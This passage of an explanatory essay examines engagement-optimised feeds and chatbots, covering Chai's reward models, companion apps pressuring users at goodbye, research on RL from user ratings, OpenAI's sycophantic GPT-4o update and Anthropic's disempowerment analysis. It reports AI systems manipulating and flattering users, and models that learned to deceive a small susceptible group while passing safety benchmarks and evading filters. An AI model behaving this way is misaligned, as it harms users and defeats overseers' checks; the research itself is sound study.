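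X has recently made similar changes. In July 2026 it began to prioritize replies from people a user already follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. In November it added labels for posts that fish for replies. Its published code describes a rule that ignores predicted replies when ranking a labelled post, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. The rule would remove one way of gaming the score, but replies to other posts would still count toward it whether they make either person's day better or worse.

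Platforms can use satisfaction surveys to ask users about value directly. Surveys yield far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether changes that increase use also increase satisfaction. The result depends on which sessions a platform compares. In the example above, with *p* and *q* both at 0.8, the expected net value of a session of *t* items is 1.5 + 0.5t, so a survey would correctly show that longer sessions are better for users on average. Yet users would get 10 per session without the moreishness, against 6 with it. The platform would discover this only by surveying people who had different versions of the feed.

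A platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the same example, users want five items and consume nine, so they regret four. Cutting regretted use to zero is a poor goal by itself, because someone who never opens the app has none. Where value and moreishness rise together, the best feed in the earlier example still includes about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

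### Why retention is not wellbeing

Retention, meaning whether people still use a product weeks or months later, looks like a more serious test than a click because it gives users a chance to tire of a feed that wastes their time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how recommender systems moved from clicks, views and likes to "long-term value", which, according to the paper, platforms mostly measured by retention or sustained engagement. Such measures often miss harms like addiction and weaker human relationships, and can make them worse. The paper, by researchers at Google, extends this lesson to language models.

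In the two-selves model, a user returns as long as the expected net value of a session is above zero. Someone who gains 1 from a 14-item session therefore comes back as reliably as someone who gains 10 from a five-item session. Falling retention can indicate that the feed has negative net value for some users, but high retention cannot show that the feed is close to the best it could be. If users misjudge the value of their sessions, retention may stay high even when the feed leaves them worse off.

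Retention also depends on what else a person could do with the time, the *W* in the formula. When a user's friends move their conversations to a platform, evenings away from it become lonelier and she has more reason to log in. Her retention rises even though the feed is no better, and her life may be worse than when she could easily reach her friends elsewhere. Similarly, a user might return to a chatbot more often because she has fewer people to talk to.

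Denton and colleagues mention platforms that have built wellbeing measures from direct user feedback or tried to encourage healthier use with nudges. They still regard measuring and optimising for long-term wellbeing as an open problem in recommender systems.

### What happened when people were paid to leave

A direct way to test whether continued use benefits people is to pay some of them to stop. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports two randomised experiments that did this before the 2020 US election. According to Northeastern University, they included nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before election day, while the control groups did so for only the first week.

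The researchers combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. By the end, it was 0.060 SD better among people who had left Facebook for the full six weeks than among the controls, and 0.041 SD better among those who had left Instagram. These people would presumably have kept using the platforms otherwise, yet on average they felt slightly better without them. A company that took their continued use as proof of benefit would have been wrong about whether its platform improved or worsened their mood.

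The effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who took the full Facebook break would have a better score than a randomly chosen control about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the break made no difference. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that the researchers equate the effect to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

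According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025), the improvements amount to 15–22% of what people typically gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. That implies a typical gain from treatment of about 0.27 SD. A fifth of that is a small benefit for one person giving up Facebook, but it could matter a good deal across a platform with billions of users.

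A small average effect can also hide large differences between users. A mean effect of 0.06 SD could arise if one user in ten improved by 0.6 SD and the rest did not change. The experiments show some signs of variation. Most of the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and most of the Instagram effect from women under 25, and Business Today reports an improvement of 0.111 SD for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. But these subgroup analyses were exploratory, so other experiments would need to confirm the results, and even the largest effect is modest.

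People who dispute the importance of these results can also point out that the weeks before a presidential election are an unusually tense time to be on social media, so leaving might help less in a quiet month. But participants moved much of their time to other apps, so the experiments may understate the benefit of giving up social media altogether. People also use Facebook for reasons other than mood, so someone who missed her friends' news for six weeks might have felt calmer but still lost something she valued.

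Deactivation also removes everything at once, including the ranking, the advertisements and the friends, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from ranking for engagement, or whether a better-ranked feed would have been better for people than no feed. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign users to different rankings and follow their wellbeing for weeks.

A developer could run the same kind of trial with different levels of warmth. A simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD between them. Adjusting for each person's wellbeing at the start would reduce that number, because much of the variation between people exists before the trial begins.

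## Chatbots trained to keep people talking

A social media feed ranks existing posts, but a chatbot generates each message for one user, so its developer can train it towards whatever keeps that user talking. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was doing this by early 2023.

### What Chai rewarded

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how the company turned ordinary use into training data. Paying people to compare tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from three things users already did:

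- Users kept talking or stopped. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it.
- Users could press a button to regenerate a reply. Any reply they left alone counted as engaging.
- Users gave between one and four stars when the app asked for a rating, which it did for 5% of replies.

Suppose a conversation contains six replies and the user regenerates the third. The first method marks every reply except the last as engaging, and the second marks every reply except the third. If a label requires both, only replies 1, 2, 4 and 5 count as engaging.

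The researchers trained a small language model on millions of these labelled replies to predict whether a new reply would earn a good label. For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself stayed the same. Choosing from eight candidates instead of four made conversations about 7% longer but doubled the cost of generating replies. Each extra second of waiting also shortened conversations by about 3%.

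In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three versions of the scoring model with the same chatbot without one:

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users were still active on day 30 without the scoring model, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%. The abstract also mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in the paper's results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

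The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, the pattern fits Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, in which a platform can prolong a session without giving the user more reason to come back.

Star ratings, the closest of the three labels to approval, worked poorly for prolonging conversations. A scoring model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was indistinguishable from zero. One trained to predict replies with three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

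The researchers did not measure mood, loneliness or later regret. They treated engagement as evidence of enjoyment, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and return more often. They also did not report whether the selected replies were warmer than the others. The experiment therefore shows only that a developer can raise retention with an inexpensive filter.

### What developers have done since

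Chai's researchers soon used retention to evaluate safety measures too. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) found that some moderation could increase retention, while heavy-handed moderation put users off. This is encouraging for safeguards that users like, but it gives a company no reason to keep one that lowers retention.

CHAI, as the company now writes its name, has published a timeline of its later models. In May 2023 it began to train the chatbot itself, using reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". It reports that a new training method raised engagement by 20% in March 2024 and that another raised it by 15% a year later. In November 2025 it started work on larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it says both rose by 25% the following month.

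By July 2026 the company had revenue of more than $100 million a year, according to PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release. In it the founder, William Beauchamp, says one of the two aims of the app's safety system is the "long-term wellbeing" of customers and the community. The release describes content moderation and tests in which staff try to break the safeguards, but gives no data on users' wellbeing.

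Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of similar work, covering 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward signal came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

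Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how many days people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much active users did.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the preference model favoured its replies over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scored too highly. Meta discovered this because it also measured engagement directly, and it now tries to keep the win rate below 65%. A version that raised engagement while making people lonelier would still pass these checks.

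### What happens at goodbye

Labeling replies by whether the user keeps talking gives an odd result when the user wants to leave. If a user says goodnight, the chatbot answers "Sleep well" and the user goes to bed, the reply counts as a failure, while a reply that drew out one more message would have counted as a success.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

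| App | Farewells met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the counts. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, an announcement of a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, gives "over one-third". Most often the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. At other times it implied that it would suffer if left alone, or it pressed the user for an answer.

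Many people close an app without saying goodbye. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though they were much more common in long conversations. If people say goodbye about as often on the other five apps, roughly 4 to 9% of conversations on those apps would include one of these replies, and the heaviest users would probably see them most often.

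The audit doesn't establish that training for engagement causes this behaviour. Chai, which has a long public record of such training, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, some of which may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, does show that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

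The apps have changed since the audit. Talkie had 11 million monthly users when Apple removed it from the App Store in November 2026 over sexual content (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to company documents cited in *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (IANS, 2026).

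### Staying without enjoying it

To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

People who got an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective alternative was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies, which used guilt, pressure or pretended physical restraint, led to between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

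The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in messages. That multiple is high mainly because few people answer a normal goodbye. The hook kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer on average. That would add up to about 38 minutes over four weeks if it happened every night and worked equally well each time.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty the reply made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then tested whether each reply raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not any extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

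A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with an ordinary goodbye after conversations of five or 15 minutes. The length of the conversation made no significant difference. After 15 minutes, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but barely changed expected enjoyment, which was 57 with the hook and 58 without it. This comparison is stronger evidence than the first analysis because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not people's feelings. Curiosity and enjoyment also tend to go together, so it is hard to separate their effects on whether people stay.

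The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued in the first experiment. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many people were just being polite. If engagement were measured by the number of messages sent, all of these messages would count.

In Robinson and Berridge's terms, the hook increased something like wanting without increasing liking, though curiosity about one withheld sentence is much weaker than a craving. Warmth did not keep people there either. The ordinary goodbye was kind ("Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day"), and people who received it left soonest. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is a clear case of relationship-seeking behaviour, but it kept people for less time than the more neutral promise of one more thing. A developer could remove such hooks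 and keep the friendly tone.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the pretence of restraint. After the hook it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A company that watched retention might therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep the hook, which prolonged conversations most. The HBS AI Institute's announcement adds that people who suspect manipulation are less likely to stay out of curiosity, which gives users some defence.

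The participants were paid and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Someone who needs to sleep may be less likely than these participants to keep talking, while someone attached to a companion after months of use may be more likely to. None of the experiments tracked participants' wellbeing afterwards, which outcome studies of companion chatbots address.

### When a few users reward harm

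Chai's first system could choose only among replies its chatbot already produced, whereas reinforcement learning changes what a chatbot produces. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn from users' ratings through reinforcement learning. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. The model held short conversations with users simulated by other language models in four settings: therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice on personal decisions and political questions. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process.

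The researchers arranged for some harmful replies to earn good ratings. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies, which misled users or supported choices that would hurt them. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning in the therapy-like setting, it almost always justified these replies as for the user's own good.

The researchers also varied that setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a small minority rewarded harmful replies. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background and treated them badly, but still gave everyone else appropriate answers.

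A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful advice earns one from 10% and 90%. With 2% of users susceptible, the overall approval rates are:

sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 79.0%

harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%

harmful advice for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%

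Treating the two groups differently wins the most approval. The developer sees a rise of 1.2 points and has good reason to think the model has improved. The rise would be smaller if the minority were smaller, but there would still be one as long as the model could tell the groups apart.

Average wellbeing scores can hide the damage too. Suppose a new version lowers the WHO-5 scores of the susceptible 2% by ten points and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the average falls by 0.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, that is a drop of 0.01 SD, and a simple trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the other 98% each gained one point, the average would rise by nearly 0.8 points and the version would look beneficial.

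Among the susceptible users alone, the loss is half a standard deviation, which a trial could detect with about 63 of them in each group. Researchers would need to sample around 3,200 people per group at random to find that many, far fewer than 157,000. But they would have to know in advance which traits to look for.

Standard safety tests also missed the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with a user group that was 2% susceptible showed no difference. Those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

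Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting, and in one setting the model switched from an obvious deception to a subtler one that the filter was less likely to catch.

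All of these experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The results therefore show what training does with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of users need to give it, and that people do sometimes reward flattery or rate a reply before its consequences appear. They add that repeatedly deploying such models to real users would be costly and ethically doubtful. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers, though the stakes were lower.

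That reply makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Real susceptible users may give few ratings, or may be harder to identify than the simulated ones. The effect appeared even when users weren't explicitly described as gullible, and it also appeared in larger models when all users rewarded harm. However, commercial developers' other reward signals, including ones for safety, could outweigh a small gain in approval. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o offers evidence from actual users.

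## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what thumbs-up ratings reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on ratings from real users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people, and published a longer explanation on 2 May. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

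### How the update passed its tests

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the chatbot remembers past conversations, and used fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.2 points. With one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.3, and with two it leads by 0.1. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so training makes flattering answers more common. A team that tested the changes one at a time would see the candid answer score higher in every test.

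OpenAI employees told the Times that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the Times. In OpenAI's A/B test, users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

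The doubts came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and started a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

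OpenAI chose good numbers from users over the impressions of a few experts and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

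The A/B test may still have measured approval correctly. The people who complained on social media were a small and vocal group, and most users may have gone on liking HH. Alternatively, praise that pleases someone in one conversation can start to annoy her after twenty, or once she sees that the model praises everyone else's ideas too. The test results can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, OpenAI withdrew the model because it judged the model's behaviour to be bad for users, even though the model had done well on approval.

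That was a judgment about the answers, and OpenAI did not base it on any measure of users' wellbeing. HH was the default for only about four days, while the WHO-5 questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so an effect would have been hard to detect even in a well-prepared study.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But according to the Times, HH also did better on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up. OpenAI dealt with the problem more directly by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

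### The version that came back

OpenAI restored a model from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the Times, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

The new thumbs signal therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Altman and other leaders had received strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI already used ratings in some form before the April update, so ratings may have contributed to GG's behaviour too, but neither account shows how much.

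The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had a crisis anyway, so the count can't show how many crises the chatbot caused or worsened. The conversations are better evidence of how the model behaved. For example, it told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

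### What happened when OpenAI reduced the warmth

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

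Some users felt they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6% did both. One user mourned a chatbot called Rui, which they believed could not exist without GPT-4o, and another described losing a "partner in my creative business".

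The posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent the protesters better than they do ChatGPT's users as a whole. Many protesters also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights and consent (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. People can resent a forced change whether or not the old product was good for them, as many Coca-Cola drinkers did when New Coke replaced the original.

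OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, within 24 hours according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". But Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, so users who chose GPT-4o were no longer guaranteed to get it.

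By October the company was moving back towards a warmer chatbot. Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

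In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described a new version of the company's most-used model as "warmer". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that users could also choose new presets such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list more changes to response style in early 2026 and describe one of them, to GPT-5.3 Instant, as a direct response to user feedback on tone and conversational flow.

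OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so the percentage understates its appeal. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

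The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active eight months after the model was withdrawn. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others can run it. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, calling the news "painful" and the replacement worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Part of the earlier reaction may therefore have been due to familiarity rather than GPT-4o's warmth.

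### Whether the loss shows a benefit

Julian De Freitas, who led the study of companion apps' replies to goodbyes, has also studied grief after personality updates. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), De Freitas and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the switch to GPT-5 and a February 2023 update that abruptly removed erotic role-play from the companion app Replika.

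| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Among posts about losing an attachment, 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These figures are based on word counts, and nobody clinically assessed the people who wrote the posts. Unhappy users may also post more after an update while contented ones stay quiet, so the share of negative posts can rise faster than the share of unhappy users.

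The grief has two very different explanations. One is that GPT-4o was doing people good, as many of them said, and OpenAI took away a real source of support. One user in Lai's sample credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can make people more resilient by giving them a sense of security, and that the danger is their vulnerability to whatever the company does next.

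The alternative is that people had become attached to something that wasn't helping them, or was harming them. A person can miss a chatbot that agreed with her about every quarrel, even if she was losing friends because of it. Her attachment wouldn't show that the chatbot was good for her, just as continued use didn't show benefit in the Facebook experiments. Grief fits both explanations, because people grieve for what they are attached to, whether or not it helped them.

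Measuring wellbeing some months later could help to separate them. Suppose a group's average WHO-5 score is 60 while they use GPT-4o and 52 a month after they lose it. If the score is still 52 after six months, the model was probably helping. If it returns to 60, people enjoyed the model but got no lasting benefit from it, and if it climbs to 65, the model was probably lowering their wellbeing. All three cases look the same after one month, which is as far as the Reddit data go. Researchers would also need a comparison group who kept their usual chatbot, since wellbeing changes for other reasons.

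It is also unclear exactly what users lost. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations, such as one with a lonely person and one with someone having panic attacks, five times each on GPT-4o and two newer models. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 10. Three of the six measures are the most relevant here:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
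|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the differences in the other two measures were. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

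Their data don't establish that. They instructed every model to "be warm", which could hide a difference in the models' usual tone. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, so there was little room for one to score higher than the others. They also tested the smallest GPT-5 model, and they used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, where, as Wu points out, the company has kept no dated copy of the last version that ChatGPT users had. The results suggest that a model can recognise and acknowledge feelings as well as GPT-4o did while detecting danger more reliably. People may have missed the agreement, the phrasing, or simply the chatbot they knew, and experiments that vary tone and agreement separately can help distinguish these explanations.

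### What users reward in Claude

The April update was one release from one company. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider pattern in conversations with Claude. They searched for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. It comes in three kinds:

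- Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot could give the user a false picture of the world, for instance by confirming a baseless suspicion that someone is spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

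The sycophantic reply about the silent friend ("she is obviously ignoring you") is a mild example of reality distortion. Reality distortion was most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, and its most common form was sycophantic validation.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the grades checked were within one level of a human rating. The rates are approximate, because one level is a wide margin on a four-level scale.

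Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day out of 100 million. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would underestimate how common the problem is when people ask for personal advice.

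The researchers separately sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.

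The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Most of these users kept believing what the chatbot had confirmed, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied. But approval fell well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values. Many said they regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

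The exception suggests that ratings can reflect harm once the user has noticed it. It is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign to identify these cases, and someone who has just told a chatbot that she regrets its advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Many other users who regret the advice would never return to the conversation to say so.

Ratings like these are also too rare to change the total much. In the December sample, signs of a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The researchers' detailed analysis covered 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for one, so visible signs appeared in roughly one in 50. Suppose that 70% of all ratings are positive, and that the figure is 75% for risky conversations without such signs and 20% for those with them. The approval rate for risky conversations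 as a group is then

0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 20% = 73.9%

which is still above the average. These approval rates are invented, and the mix among rated conversations may differ from the mix in December. But a reward signal trained on ratings of this kind would still favour the risky conversations, even though the people who saw the consequences strongly disliked them.

It doesn't follow that users like the risky replies because they are risky. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Someone in distress may be grateful for any answer that is kind, and might have given the careful one a thumbs-up too. Each rating in this analysis also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it.

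The raters may also differ from other users because they chose to give feedback. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, particularly after May 2025. New models or users' growing willingness to confide in Claude could explain the rise, but so could a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

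### Whether a preference model makes it worse

Because developers don't have to train on raw thumbs-up data, Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a claim or tell the user what to do, and kept the 360 that most often produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies for each conversation, and another Claude model judged whether each reply was disempowering.

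The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model picks one of N replies, as the scoring model did in Chai's early system. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result. For comparison, they made one artificial scorer that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and another that always picked them.

Suppose half of all possible replies to a prompt are disempowering. A scorer that avoids them ends up with one only if all N replies are of that kind, which has a probability of 0.5^N. A scorer that seeks them out finds one with a probability of 1 − 0.5^N, and an indifferent scorer picks one half of the time, whatever N is:

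| Replies to choose from, N | Scorer that avoids them | Indifferent scorer | Scorer that seeks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% |

With the real preference model, much as with the indifferent scorer, the rate of disempowering replies changed little as N increased. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because the preference model's training also covered honesty and harm. But a flat average can hide opposite preferences on different prompts, and Sharma and colleagues infer that the model sometimes scores a disempowering reply higher than a better one.

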